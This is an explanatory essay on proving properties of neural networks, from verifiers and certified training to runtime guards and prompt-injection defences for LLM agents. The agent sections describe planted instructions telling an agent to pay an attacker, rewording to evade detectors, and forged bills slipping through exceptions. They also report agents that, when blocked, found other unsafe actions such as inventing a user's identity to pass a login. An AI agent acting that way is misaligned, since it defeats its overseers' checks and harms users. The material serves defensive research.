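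A network that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) for x between 0 and 1 always outputs 0. Interval arithmetic bounds each term within [0, 1] but doesn't track that the two terms are equal, so it returns [−1, 1] for their difference. Intel's symbolic simulator loses the same kind of information when it evaluates X ⊕ X as X. Cutting the input range in half only narrows the answer to [−0.5, 0.5], and no finite number of cuts brings it to exactly 0.

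Linear bounds track how each neuron depends on the input. When x lies between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) equals x, so the program computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) as x − x and gets 0. A neuron is called stable if its input cannot change sign within the range, as in this case. For an unstable neuron, the program uses two straight lines that enclose the graph of ReLU. If x lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is never above (x + 1)/2 and never below x/2. The upper line for one term minus the lower line for the other is (x + 1)/2 − x/2 = 1/2, so the bounds show only that the output lies in [−0.5, 0.5].

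A verifier can then split the problem. For x between −1 and 0, both terms are 0. For x between 0 and 1, both are x. The output is 0 in either case, so a single split gives the exact answer. Branch and bound repeats this. It calculates bounds, splits any piece still undecided, and stops when it has proved every piece or found a counterexample. It can split on whether a neuron is active or split the range of an input, which works well for ACAS Xu because those networks have only five inputs.

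In the worst case, the number of pieces doubles with every neuron. But each split tightens the bounds on other neurons and can make them stable. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the neurons in an ACAS Xu network was enough to make all the others stable.

### How far the tools have come

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) compares verifiers every year on networks and properties that researchers submit. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best tools again combined linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

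Three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. One of them, PyRAT, took less than three seconds for most of those proofs, whereas Reluplex had taken between about five minutes and two days per proof, depending on the property. Faster hardware explains part of the difference. The largest network in the competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties that researchers had submitted for it, some of which allow only a single pixel to change.

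These scores do not measure what share of real networks' properties a tool could prove. Researchers choose the problems, often removing those that are too easy, and sometimes simplify a network so that the tools can read it.

Vibecheck, the second-place tool, settled 3,108 problems without a recorded error. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code. AI can evidently make good verifiers less work to build, but using a program that nobody has proved correct adds a lot to the trusted base.

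### What about transformers?

Verification is harder for transformers because their inputs have no fixed length. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) found that it is undecidable whether a transformer accepts any input at all when its numbers have unlimited precision, as theorists usually assume. Real computers store each number in a fixed number of bits, which makes the question decidable, but in some cases the time needed still grows at least exponentially.

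*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) shows that the question is EXPSPACE-complete for a simplified transformer in which each position attends to exactly one other. Under standard assumptions, this means that no method can always answer it in less than doubly exponential time, a power of 2 whose exponent is itself exponential in the size of the transformer. Deciding whether two such transformers accept the same texts is also EXPSPACE-complete, so equivalence checking, the most routine kind of proof in chip design, is intractable in general.

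The reason is that a small transformer can recognise extremely long texts. It can, for example, accept a text only if it lists the binary numbers 0000, 0001, 0010 and so on in the right order, with further conditions on the symbols between them. Bergsträßer and colleagues build on this idea to construct transformers whose shortest accepted text is doubly exponentially long, too long for any real model's context window. If the length of the text is limited, anyone can confirm a violation by running the model on the text, so the problem is no harder in principle than for ReLU networks. The result rules out a practical method for texts of every length, but we can infer little from it about texts of a few thousand words.

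Verifiers have handled only tiny transformers. The VNN-COMP competition includes two that classify small images, each with about 70,000 weights, two or three layers, and an accuracy of around 60%. The property to prove is that changing each value in an image by at most one brightness step never changes the network's answer. Of 200 problems, α,β-CROWN proved 123. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but this is weak evidence. The benchmark's designers had removed nearly all the cases with a counterexample, so a false proof would have been hard to detect, and the organisers counted ten of ACT's answers on other problems as wrong.

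For text, researchers have so far mostly verified a small network that takes its input from a language model. In a VNN-COMP benchmark called safeNLP, an unverified language model converts each sentence into numbers, and a network with 128 hidden neurons classifies the result. One network has to recognise when users ask whether they are talking to a robot. The designers rephrased each sentence in many ways and computed the smallest box, in 30 dimensions, that contains all the versions of it. The network has to give every point in the box the same class.

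Tools proved this for 418 of the 1,080 boxes in the competition and found counterexamples in the rest. A counterexample may be a point that doesn't correspond to any sentence. A proof covers a new phrasing of the question only if the language model places that phrasing inside the box.

### Training networks for the checker

Developers can train a network to be easy to verify as well as accurate. In certified training, a program calculates interval bounds for each training image and all the permitted changes to it, then adjusts the weights to reduce the worst error that those bounds allow. The resulting weights make the network resistant to the changes and keep the bounds tight.

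Interval bounds overestimate the worst-case error, so training a network only on them constrains it too much and reduces its accuracy. Many newer methods combine this overestimate with a second figure, usually an underestimate, which is the error under the most harmful input change that a quick search can find. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2022) found in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* that training on tighter bounds instead often produces worse networks, because the error becomes harder to minimise.

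Ladner and colleagues report results for six networks produced by a recent method of this kind. All have seven layers, and three are wider versions of the other three. For each network, α,β-CROWN ran for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images. "Proved" is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which there is a proof that no permitted change alters the answer.

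| Images | Change per value | Network | Correct | Proved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 steps | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 steps | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 steps | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 steps | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 step | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 step | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

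Ordinary networks have classified over 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly for years, so training for proofs lowers accuracy by more than ten percentage points when the proofs cover changes of two steps, and by almost forty when they cover eight. The largest LipNeXt network, whose architecture limits its sensitivity, is about nine percentage points more accurate than the standard network for two steps, and its certificates need no separate verifier. It certifies a smaller share of images at distance 0.42 than the standard network does at two steps, but that distance allows a change of about 1.9 steps in every value and much larger changes in a few values.

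The wide network for two steps may be more robust than the standard one, even though it appears less so. If every undecided image were safe, its proved share would be 74.6%, compared with at most 72.6% for the standard network. The check is too slow to settle which is better, and the 1,433 undecided images alone used over 16 days of computing time. Ladner and colleagues warn that such verification is becoming a major bottleneck, since better training is of limited use if establishing the guarantee takes too much computation.

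Another approach is to reduce the number of splits the verifier needs. In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2019) train networks to have more stable neurons. A neuron whose input lies between l and u is stable when l and u have the same sign, which makes l × u positive. Training therefore adds a penalty that falls as l × u rises. The researchers also set small weights to zero, which leaves the verifier with less to calculate.

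Removing weights alone made some infeasible checks feasible, and stable neurons then made verification another 4 to 13 times faster. Xiao and colleagues call this co-design, and it has the same aim as Lungu's search for processor features that keep proofs small. But a stable neuron behaves linearly throughout the range, so a network with many of them can respond to small changes only in simple ways. Their CIFAR-10 network for changes of two steps was about 61% accurate and had proofs for about 46% of the images, far below the figures for 2026.

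How easy a network is to check depends partly on how its function is written down. A program called Relusplitter rewrites a network to have more unstable neurons but exactly the same outputs. Its designers submitted 120 problems to VNN-COMP, including the originals and their rewritten versions. α,β-CROWN solved them all, but some weaker tools solved fewer than half. Developers who want a verifiable network therefore have some freedom to choose a form that is easier to check without changing what the network does.

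### What bounds cannot certify

*Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2020) proves that, for any continuous function on a limited range of inputs and any tolerance, some ReLU network approximates the function and has simple interval bounds that are correct to within that tolerance. But the theorem does not guarantee that the network is small or that training will find it.

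In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021), the same three researchers proved that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a true statement about its robustness around those points that interval bounds cannot prove. This is compatible with the earlier theorem, which lets the designer choose a network to suit the function, because the later theorem allows the statement to be chosen after the network is fixed.

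Linear bounds can also overestimate a network's output. A network can compute the larger of two numbers x and y as y + ReLU(x − y). If both lie between 0 and 1, the true maximum is 1. Interval arithmetic adds the highest possible values of the two terms and gets 2. Since x − y lies between −1 and 1, a linear upper bound on ReLU(x − y) is (x − y + 1)/2. Adding y gives an upper bound of (x + y + 1)/2 on the output, which has a maximum of 1.5.

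No choice of network removes this gap entirely. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, proved that no ReLU network for such a function can be analysed exactly using bounds that treat each neuron separately, even the tightest ones. Branch and bound avoids this limit by splitting the problem into cases. If x is at least y, the output is x, and otherwise it is y, so a single split gives the correct maximum of 1. Certified training can therefore reduce the need for splitting but cannot in general remove it.

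### From a network to a whole system

A proof about a network is useful only if it supports a proof about the system that contains it. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2025) gives a small but complete example, in which a car must always stay on a road 6 metres wide while driving in a crosswind. At each time step, a sensor measures the car's distance from the centre line with an error of at most 0.25, and a small neural network then adjusts the car's sideways speed. The wind speed changes by at most 1 per step.

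Let x be the current sensor reading and y the previous one. If the car kept moving as before, its next reading would be about x + (x − y) = 2x − y. The network should cancel this movement, so it has to satisfy

|network(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25

whenever both readings are at most 3.25 from the centre. The next position then has four sources of error: less than 1.25 from the network, up to 1 from the change in the wind, up to 0.5 from the current reading, which counts twice, and up to 0.25 from the previous one. They add up to less than 3, which is half the width of the road. The next reading is therefore also within 3.25, and the argument can start again. Like the water level in the tank, staying on the road is an invariant, and the network's contribution to it is a single inequality that a verifier can check.

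Specialised verifiers are good at such inequalities but cannot do the rest of the argument. Proof assistants such as Agda can, but the largest network that anyone had verified entirely inside one had only a few hundred neurons. Daggitt and colleagues therefore use a verifier for the inequalities and a proof assistant for the rest. They also describe a problem they call the embedding gap. The proof about the whole system uses metres, but the network's inputs are rescaled to between 0 and 1, and someone who writes the property separately for each tool can easily get the conversion wrong. In their language, the user writes the property once, in metres, and software translates it for training, for the verifier and for the proof assistant.

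This works because the car's property, unlike recognising a pedestrian, is a short formula about two numbers.

### Proofs about numbers that computers do not use

Most verifiers' proofs, like the guarantees for Lipschitz networks, assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216 because the format cannot store 16,777,217. So (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 gives 0, while (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 gives 1. A neuron adds many numbers, and different processors may add them in different orders, so the same neuron can give different results on different processors.

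In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2021) showed that attackers can exploit floating-point error. They looked for images for which a verifier's proof barely succeeded, then found permitted changes to those images that altered the network's answer when it was actually run. They also designed networks that made another verifier give wrong results.

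A verifier that allows for its own rounding errors can still be wrong about what a deployed network will output. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish between bounding that output and bounding the network's exact output. They built networks that detect the order or precision of the machine's arithmetic, as the sum above does, and change their behaviour accordingly. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. They argue that covering every way a machine might carry out the calculation would take far more computation. These were deliberate laboratory attacks, and an honestly trained network is unlikely to contain such a detector. But anyone who relies on proofs because they distrust the developer has to consider such attacks.

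Ordinary verification also has this problem. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, found counterexamples that violated a property on one kind of hardware but not on another. They therefore scored the results twice, once strictly and once with a tolerance of one millionth. Excluding SobolBox, whose positive answers are not proofs, the number of answers counted as wrong rose from 7 to 58. Since 2026, a counterexample can overturn another tool's proof only if it violates the property exactly on a fixed reference system. This makes the scoring reproducible, but the organisers admit that borderline cases still depend on how the machine calculates.

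Verifiers also contain programming errors. In 2026, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that counted as wrong. One set of test problems uses the construction from the NP-completeness proof to turn a hundred 3-SAT puzzles into networks. The organisers know in advance which puzzles have a solution, so they can use them to catch faulty verifiers.

Komendantskaya (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, considers it close to infeasible to verify a mature verifier directly, and describes a way to avoid having to trust it. The verifier Marabou can produce a certificate for each proof, which lists the cases it distinguished and shows that the remaining linear inequalities in each case contradict each other. Suppose a case requires x + y ≤ 1, x ≥ 1 and y ≥ 0.5. Adding the last two gives x + y ≥ 1.5, which contradicts the first. By Farkas' lemma, some combination like this exists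 whenever linear inequalities have no solution.

Checking a certificate takes only multiplication and addition. Researchers have written a checker that uses exact arithmetic and proved it correct. This protects against errors in the verifier, Marabou, but the certificate still applies to a version of the network that computes without rounding. A proof about the deployed network also requires a bound on its rounding errors, and the property must hold by a margin larger than that bound.

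### Networks made of logic gates

A network that calculates only with zeros and ones does no rounding. In a logic-gate network, each neuron is one of the 16 possible gates with two inputs, such as "and" or "exactly one of the two". Training needs quantities that change smoothly, so during training each neuron is a weighted mixture of all 16 gates, with formulas in place of the gates (for example, a × b for "and" and a + b − ab for "or"). Afterwards, each neuron keeps only the gate with the largest weight. The result is a digital circuit, which engineers can check with the same kinds of solver they use for chips.

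Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, translated logic gate networks into logic formulas and used a solver to check robustness and fairness. The properties they checked cover all possible inputs, not just those near a few test images, but their networks were small. Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues (2024), in *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, report 86.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 61 million gates, but they were aiming for speed and did not verify the network.

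Building networks from logic gates does not remove the worst-case difficulty of checking them either, because deciding whether a circuit can ever output 1 is NP-complete. Chip designers face the same difficulty, but their solvers work in practice partly because people build circuits in a regular way and can supply invariants or matching registers. A trained circuit comes with neither this regularity nor these hints unless training is designed to produce them.

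## Can a small verified part keep an unverified network within safe limits?

A developer who cannot prove anything useful about a network can still use a runtime guard to limit what it does. Only the guard needs a proof. Chip researchers have developed two versions of this idea for processors too complicated to verify.

### A checker behind the processor

A fast processor works on many instructions at once, often out of order, and holds their results until it can store them in the right order. *DIVA* (Austin, 1999) proposed leaving this complicated core unverified and adding a simple checker just before results become permanent. The core sends the checker each instruction in program order, with the inputs it used and the result it computed. The checker reads the inputs again from registers and memory, repeats the calculation and compares its values with the core's. If anything differs, it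 substitutes the correct value, discards the core's unfinished work and restarts the core. A timer triggers the same recovery if the core gets stuck.

The guarantee depends on an invariant. If all stored values are correct before an instruction, and the checker lets only the correct result through, all stored values are still correct afterwards, whatever errors the core contains.

The checker can be simple because it starts from results the core has already computed. Suppose one instruction computes b = a + 1 and the next computes c = 2b. The core has to wait for b before it can compute c, but the checker receives the core's values for both and can check them at the same time. The checker also needs no branch prediction or scheduling, and it can use slow, simple arithmetic circuits. A checker with a simpler division method would have corrected the Pentium's wrong quotients, which a second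 Pentium would have reproduced.

In simulations of nine programs, the checker slowed the processor by 3% on average and 14% at worst, mostly because it competed with the core for access to memory. Giving it its own connections to the registers and the data cache reduced the average slowdown to 0.03%. Austin expected the extra circuit area and power to be small but did not build a chip to measure them.

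The design assumes that the checker is correct, that error-correcting codes protect the stored values, and that the list of instructions reaches the checker intact. It protects only results, so a processor with such a checker could still leak secrets through its cache, as in a Spectre attack.

### Switching to a slow mode

A guard can step in only when the processor enters an unvalidated state, rather than repeating every instruction. *Engineering Trust with Semantic Guardians* (Wagner and Bertacco, 2007) gives a processor two modes. The normal mode is fast but may contain errors. The safe mode runs one instruction at a time, with features such as branch prediction turned off, so instructions cannot interfere with each other. A small circuit, the guardian, watches selected control signals. If it detects a combination that engineers have not validated, the processor discards its unfinished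 instructions, completes the next one in safe mode and then returns to normal mode.

Wagner (2008), in *An Effective Verification Solution for Modern Microprocessors*, reports that a formal tool could verify the safe mode of two small processors, one instruction type at a time, but could not verify their normal mode. The guardian took up as little as 3.5% of the simpler processor's area, excluding caches. The slowdown depends on how often the guardian intervenes, and for the simpler processor it stayed below 5% with up to six interventions per thousand clock cycles.

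Engineers can shrink the guardian by no longer trusting rare combinations. This cut its area by up to a factor of four, but the combinations Wagner removed made up 5% of the simulated cycles, so the processor would switch modes much more often.

This guarantee is weaker than it looks because the fast mode was tested but not proved. A combination counted as trusted if it had occurred at least once in simulation. The guardian for the simpler processor also monitored only 26 bits, which did not include register numbers. One bug that Wagner planted in that processor affects results passed directly between instructions through register 31. A simulation that used any other register in the same way would mark the combination as trusted, and the guardian would let the bug through.

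### A guard for a car

Control engineers call this pattern the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. An unverified high-performance controller, which can be a neural network, normally runs the machine. A simple verified controller serves as a backup, and a decision rule switches to it before the machine reaches a state where the backup could no longer keep it safe.

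A car's guard has to look ahead because the car's movement cannot be undone, whereas a processor can discard a wrong result before it has any effect. Suppose a car drives at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle and can brake at 5 m/s². Its stopping distance from speed v is v²/(2 × 5), which here is 400/10 = 40 metres. The guard must therefore start braking before the gap is shorter than 40 metres.

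The invariant is that the gap is never smaller than the stopping distance, v²/10. While the car brakes, every metre it travels reduces v² by 10, so the stopping distance and the gap both shrink by one metre and the invariant still holds.

The guard must also allow for the time until its next check. Suppose it checks ten times a second, and the network can accelerate the car at up to 2 m/s². A car moving at 20 metres a second could travel 2.01 metres before the next check and reach 20.2 metres a second, from which it needs 40.8 metres to stop. The guard can therefore leave the network in control only if the gap is at least 42.8 metres. The proof does not depend on the network's weights, so developers can retrain the network without redoing the proof.

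This guard either does nothing or brakes at full force. A control barrier function lets it intervene more smoothly. This function, h, depends on the machine's state and is zero or more in safe states. Here, h can be the spare distance, gap − v²/10. The guard limits how fast h may fall, for instance by requiring h at each check to be at least 90% of its value at the previous check.

If the gap is 60 metres at 20 metres a second, h is 20. Holding the speed for a tenth of a second reduces h to 18, exactly the 90% the rule requires, so the guard does not intervene. At a gap of 50 metres, h is 10, and holding the speed would reduce it to 8 when the rule requires 9. The guard then has to brake at about 2.5 m/s², half of full braking. As h approaches zero, the required braking approaches 5 m/s². At each step, the guard can choose the permitted action closest to the one the network proposed.

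### Finding the safe region automatically

A school formula gives the car's safe region, but for most machines someone has to search for the region. Zhu, Magill and colleagues automated that search in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (2019), for networks trained by reinforcement learning, which improves a controller by rewarding it for good results. They call the resulting guard a shield. They used a shield because they found that existing network verifiers could not handle a controller that runs indefinitely in a complicated environment.

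One example is a pendulum that a motor has to keep upright. It starts within 20 degrees of vertical and must never reach 90. A program first searches for a simple rule that imitates the network. The rule it finds is −12.05η − 5.87ω, where η is the pendulum's angle and ω its angular velocity, so the motor pushes back harder the further and faster the pendulum tips.

A solver then looks for a function E of the pendulum's state that is positive in every unsafe state, is zero or less in every starting state, and never rises from one step to the next while the simple rule is in control. If such a function exists, the simple rule can never lead to an unsafe state. If the solver finds none, the search for a rule starts again, using information from the failure.

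The proof covers only the simple rule, and the network may behave differently. While the system runs, the shield therefore predicts the state that the network's next action would produce. If E is zero or less in that state, the network keeps control. Otherwise the shield applies the simple rule, which is guaranteed to keep the pendulum in the safe region.

In simulation, the pendulum's shield never had to intervene. Over a range of control tasks, the shields reduced performance by no more than a few percent. Zhu and colleagues explain that such a crude fallback rule is enough because it only has to keep the system safe, while the network can provide the skill. They cite experiments in which a linear rule could make a robot stand but not walk efficiently.

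### What the guard takes for granted

As with the water tank, these proofs hold only if the model is right. The pendulum's model uses small time steps and approximates some of the physics with simpler formulas. The car's model assumes that the brakes slow the car at 5 m/s². On a wet road where they slow it at only 2.5 m/s², the car needs 80 metres to stop. If the guard intervenes 42.8 metres from the obstacle, the car hits it at almost 14 m/s.

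The guard's designers also have to know how large the gap is. They can easily allow for an error of up to one metre by making the guard brake a metre earlier, but a missed obstacle is harder to allow for. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, favour guards because they consider it infeasible to understand learned components well enough to trust them directly. But they point out that guards for many physical systems are difficult to build without machine learning, which may be needed to perceive other vehicles, for example. The guard's correctness then depends on an unverified network.

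Bloomfield and Rushby suggest reducing this trust with several layers of protection, different kinds of sensor, and narrower conditions of use. If two sensors each miss one obstacle in 10,000 and their failures are independent, both miss the same obstacle only once in 100 million. But fog can blind both at once, so someone has to establish how independent they are. Even one failure in 100 million is too many for the most critical systems, which must typically fail less than once in a billion demands, a rate too low for testing alone to establish.

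A guard also needs a safe fallback. A processor with a checker or a guardian still produces the right answer, only later, but a car on a motorway may have no safe fallback. An agent that handles bank payments can usually refuse a payment safely, but refusing leaves the task unfinished.

### Limiting what a language model can write

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text, and a separate program called a decoder picks one. In constrained decoding, the decoder first removes every fragment that cannot lead to valid text under a given grammar.

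Suppose a payment command must consist of "pay", a space and one to four digits. Right after the space, the decoder allows only a digit. After the fourth digit, it allows only the end-of-text marker. Every completed command then has the right form and an amount of at most 9,999, whatever the model's weights. Output layers that keep a network's answer within a range give a similar guarantee. The limit on output length must also be high enough for a whole command, or the decoder may stop partway through one.

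The guarantee covers only syntax, so the command may still pay the wrong amount. The constraint can also hide useful information. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 6%, "no" 4%, and "I don't know" 90%, but the grammar permits only the first two. The decoder rescales these to 60% and 40%, and the user receives a "yes" with no sign that the model would usually have answered "I don't know".

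Some systems apply the method to the order of commands as well as their form. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes one called Agent-C. It can, for example, require an agent to verify a customer's identity before opening the customer's records. A solver checks such rules as the model writes each command. With GPT-5, Agent-C raised the share of runs that followed the rules from 83.7% to 100% and the share of tasks completed from 66.1% to 70.6%. Task completion rose because Agent-C makes the model produce a permitted command instead of only blocking a forbidden one.

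### Tracking where data came from

An agent that reads emails, files and web pages may come across instructions that an attacker has put there, such as to send money to the attacker's account. This is called prompt injection. One defence is to look for suspicious text. Meta's LlamaFirewall, which combines such detection with other checks, reduced the rate of successful attacks on a standard benchmark by 90%, to 1.75%, according to Dantas and colleagues. But detection offers no guarantee, since an attacker can keep rewording the instruction until it goes undetected.

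CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, instead limits what the data from each source may influence. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes how it works. One language model sees the user's request but no untrusted data, and writes a program to carry it out. A second model reads the untrusted data and can return values to the program but cannot issue commands. The program runs in an interpreter that labels every value with its origin and passes those labels on to anything computed from that value. Before a sensitive command runs, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy.

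If a user asks for a summary of recent transactions, the program contains no payment command, so nothing hidden in the transactions can add one. If the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file, the program contains a payment command, but the account number is labeled "untrusted" because it comes from the file. A strict policy blocks the payment whether the bill is genuine or forged.

Such policies therefore prevent many legitimate tasks. Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on 16 banking tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, three times each. The table shows how many runs completed the task when there was no attack. It also includes their own agent, Randori, and the results they cite for TypeGuard, another 2026 system, on tasks in the workplace chat program Slack.

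| System and model | Tasks | Completed, policies off | Completed, policies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, GPT-5.2 | banking | 32 of 48 | 18 of 48 |
| CaMeL, MiMo-v2.5 | banking | 34 of 48 | 18 of 48 |
| TypeGuard | Slack | 15 of 21 | 8 of 21 |
| CaMeL | Slack | – | 7 of 21 |
| Randori, GPT-5.2 | banking | – | 36 of 48 |
| Randori, MiMo-v2.5 | banking | – | 31 of 48 |
| Randori without exceptions, MiMo-v2.5 | banking | – | 26 of 48 |

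Randori does better partly because the program it writes can declare in advance that it will accept a particular piece of untrusted data, such as the account number on a bill. Without these exceptions, Randori's advantage over CaMeL with MiMo-v2.5 falls from 13 runs to 8. With only 16 different tasks, the margins of error are around 20 percentage points or more, so even the 13-run advantage is uncertain.

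Randori also repairs its program differently. When a program fails, the agent needs the error message to fix it, but the message may contain untrusted data. Randori therefore runs and fixes the program on an artificial bank account until it works, and only then runs it on the real one.

Attacks succeeded in two of Randori's 1,296 attacked runs. In both runs, the user had asked the agent to pay whatever a file said, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The exception that lets the agent pay a genuine bill also lets it pay a forged one, because both have the same origin. Garby and colleagues regard this as a limit of all defences based on where data came from, and report that CaMeL's designers had encountered the same case.

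The near-perfect score is also weaker evidence for the labels than it seems. In about two-thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a command that the user's task would never require, so fixing the program in advance was generally enough to stop those attacks.

### Proving that the guard works

CaMeL's design did not include a proof that its tracking is complete, and Garby and colleagues found gaps. Some information could escape through a branch the program did not take, or through repeated attempts to run a program the policy had blocked. Garby and colleagues therefore designed a small programming language for agents and proved in Lean that its interpreter tracks information correctly.

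The theorem is a form of noninterference. If two runs of a program differ only in their secret inputs, their public results must have the same probabilities. Likewise, if they differ only in their untrusted inputs, their trusted results must have the same probabilities. Like the contracts that researchers proposed after Spectre, this property concerns pairs of runs. The theorem does not cover what an attacker can learn from whether a program finishes.

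It covers every program in the language, including those a language model writes while the agent is running. A program that makes no exceptions could not get around the policy, even if an attacker controlled the model that wrote it. An exception for untrusted data weakens only the protection against untrusted data, and secrets remain protected.

The developers of the agent's tools must still label each source correctly and put a check in front of every sensitive command. The theorem also treats all data sources as part of the program, but a real agent exchanges data with outside systems.

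An agent that keeps data between requests is also exposed to attacks planted during one request that could take effect during a later one. *SPA* (2026) presents a design that fixes the complete plan for each request before any tool runs. Stored data keeps its labels from one request to the next, and the model that writes the plans never receives its contents. In tests on a version of AgentDojo extended to several requests, strong enforcement again somewhat reduced the agent's ability to complete tasks.

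### Safe steps and finished tasks

Most guards for agents check one step at a time. In one study that Dantas and colleagues review, a guard blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions by agents that carried out transactions for customers. But in most settings, the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely. When the guard blocked one action, the agents often found another unsafe one, such as inventing a user's identity to get past a login check.

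Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of this finding as very low because it comes from a single unreplicated study. Agent-C's results also show that a guard doesn't have to reduce the number of tasks finished. But Agent-C replaces only one command at a time, and the survey found no system that, after a violation, plans a new series of steps guaranteed to satisfy the rules.

A guard can enforce limits on a whole series of actions if it keeps a record. Suppose the guard only limits an agent to 1,000 pounds per transaction. The agent could then make ten payments of 900 pounds and spend 9,000. If the guard instead adds up the payments and refuses any that would take the day's total above 1,000 pounds, the daily limit is an invariant. It holds whatever the model does, provided that every payment goes through the guard. But the agent could still send the whole 1,000 pounds to the wrong person,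 and the limit would also block a legitimate payment of 1,200.

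## Can what a network has learned be turned into code that can be proved correct?

A runtime guard leaves the network in the finished system. The last of the four routes instead translates what the network has learned into ordinary code that developers can prove correct. They prove that the code meets the specification, not that it matches the network. If the translation is imperfect, the code may perform worse than the network, but it still meets the specification.

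### Decision trees that imitate a controller

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) presented VIPER, a method that turns a trained controller into a decision tree. A decision tree is a set of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a ball is to the left of a certain point, and each chain of answers ends in an action.

The obvious method is to record what the network does and fit a tree to the recordings. But the tree will make mistakes, and these lead to situations that never arise when the network is in control, so the recordings don't cover them. VIPER therefore lets the tree play, works out what the network would have done in each situation, adds these answers to the data and fits a new tree, over and over. It also gives each situation s the weight

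V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a),

where V(s) is the total reward the network can expect from s, and Q(s, a) is the total if it first takes action a. A situation counts for more if the worst action there would be very costly.

In the video game Pong, a decision tree with 769 nodes (questions and actions) won every point, as did the network it imitated. Without the weights, the tree needed 7,967 nodes. Calculating how far the inputs could change without changing the tree's action took under three seconds per situation. For a comparable network, the verifier Reluplex took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes in four situations and had produced no answer after an hour in the fifth. But the tree had an easier task than the original network, because it received numbers such as the ball's position and speed, while the network worked from the picture on the screen.

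Bastani and colleagues had no model of how the real game behaves, so they could not prove that the tree always wins. They instead attempted a proof for a simplified game in which a wall replaces the opponent. A tree with 31 nodes played this game perfectly in tests. To prove that it never misses, they had to show that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 time steps. The solver found a counterexample in which the ball starts near the edge and the paddle swings back and forth and misses it. After they added one question to the tree, the solver proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses. The original network did not fail in the situation the solver found, so the error came from translating the network into a tree.

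Harder tasks need bigger trees. For a simulated running robot, the tree had 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014, compared with 4,189 for the network. Bastani and colleagues did not prove any properties of this tree. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that people cannot follow such deep trees. Engineers need to follow a tree to repair it, though verification doesn't require this.

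Zhu and colleagues, who built the shield for the pendulum, extract short formulas instead of trees. If their software can't prove a formula safe for every starting state, it shrinks the set of starting states until it can. It then picks a starting state not yet covered and looks for another formula. The resulting program has several branches, each with its own proof. When they limited the pendulum's swing to 23 degrees, the program needed three branches. The network alone exceeded this limit in 60 of 1,000 simulated runs.

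Researchers obtained a verified program for each of their 15 control tasks. But the programs running alone took longer to bring the machine to a steady state than the networks with the programs as guards, from about 3% longer for an electric motor to three and a half times as long for a self-driving car. This is a good reason to keep the network and use the program only as a guard.

Zhu and colleagues tried to train a one-line formula directly to balance a pendulum with a weak motor, but failed despite many adjustments. When they instead searched for a formula that imitated a trained network, they quickly found one that worked. This result supports Tegmark and Omohundro's argument that networks are better than programs at discovering a solution.

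### Reading an algorithm from the network's internal states

These methods look only at what the network does. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, extract an algorithm from what happens inside it. Their method, MIPS, uses recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and carry an internal state from each step to the next. It works as follows:

1. Train networks of different sizes and keep the smallest one found that gets every test right.
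2. Simplify its weights. Many different sets of weights compute the same function, so the software converts them to a standard form and rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.
3. Record the internal states and group those that are nearly identical.
4. List in a table how each input changes the state and the output, find the simplest formula that fits the table, and insert it into a Python program.

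In a network trained to add two binary numbers, about 10,000 recorded states formed four groups. Four groups can represent two bits, which turned out to be the digit just written and the carry. The network had learned to add with a carry, like the two-bit adder circuit. Other networks store whole numbers. For example, states at 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 would be separated by multiples of 1.5, so they could represent 1, 2, 4 and 5.

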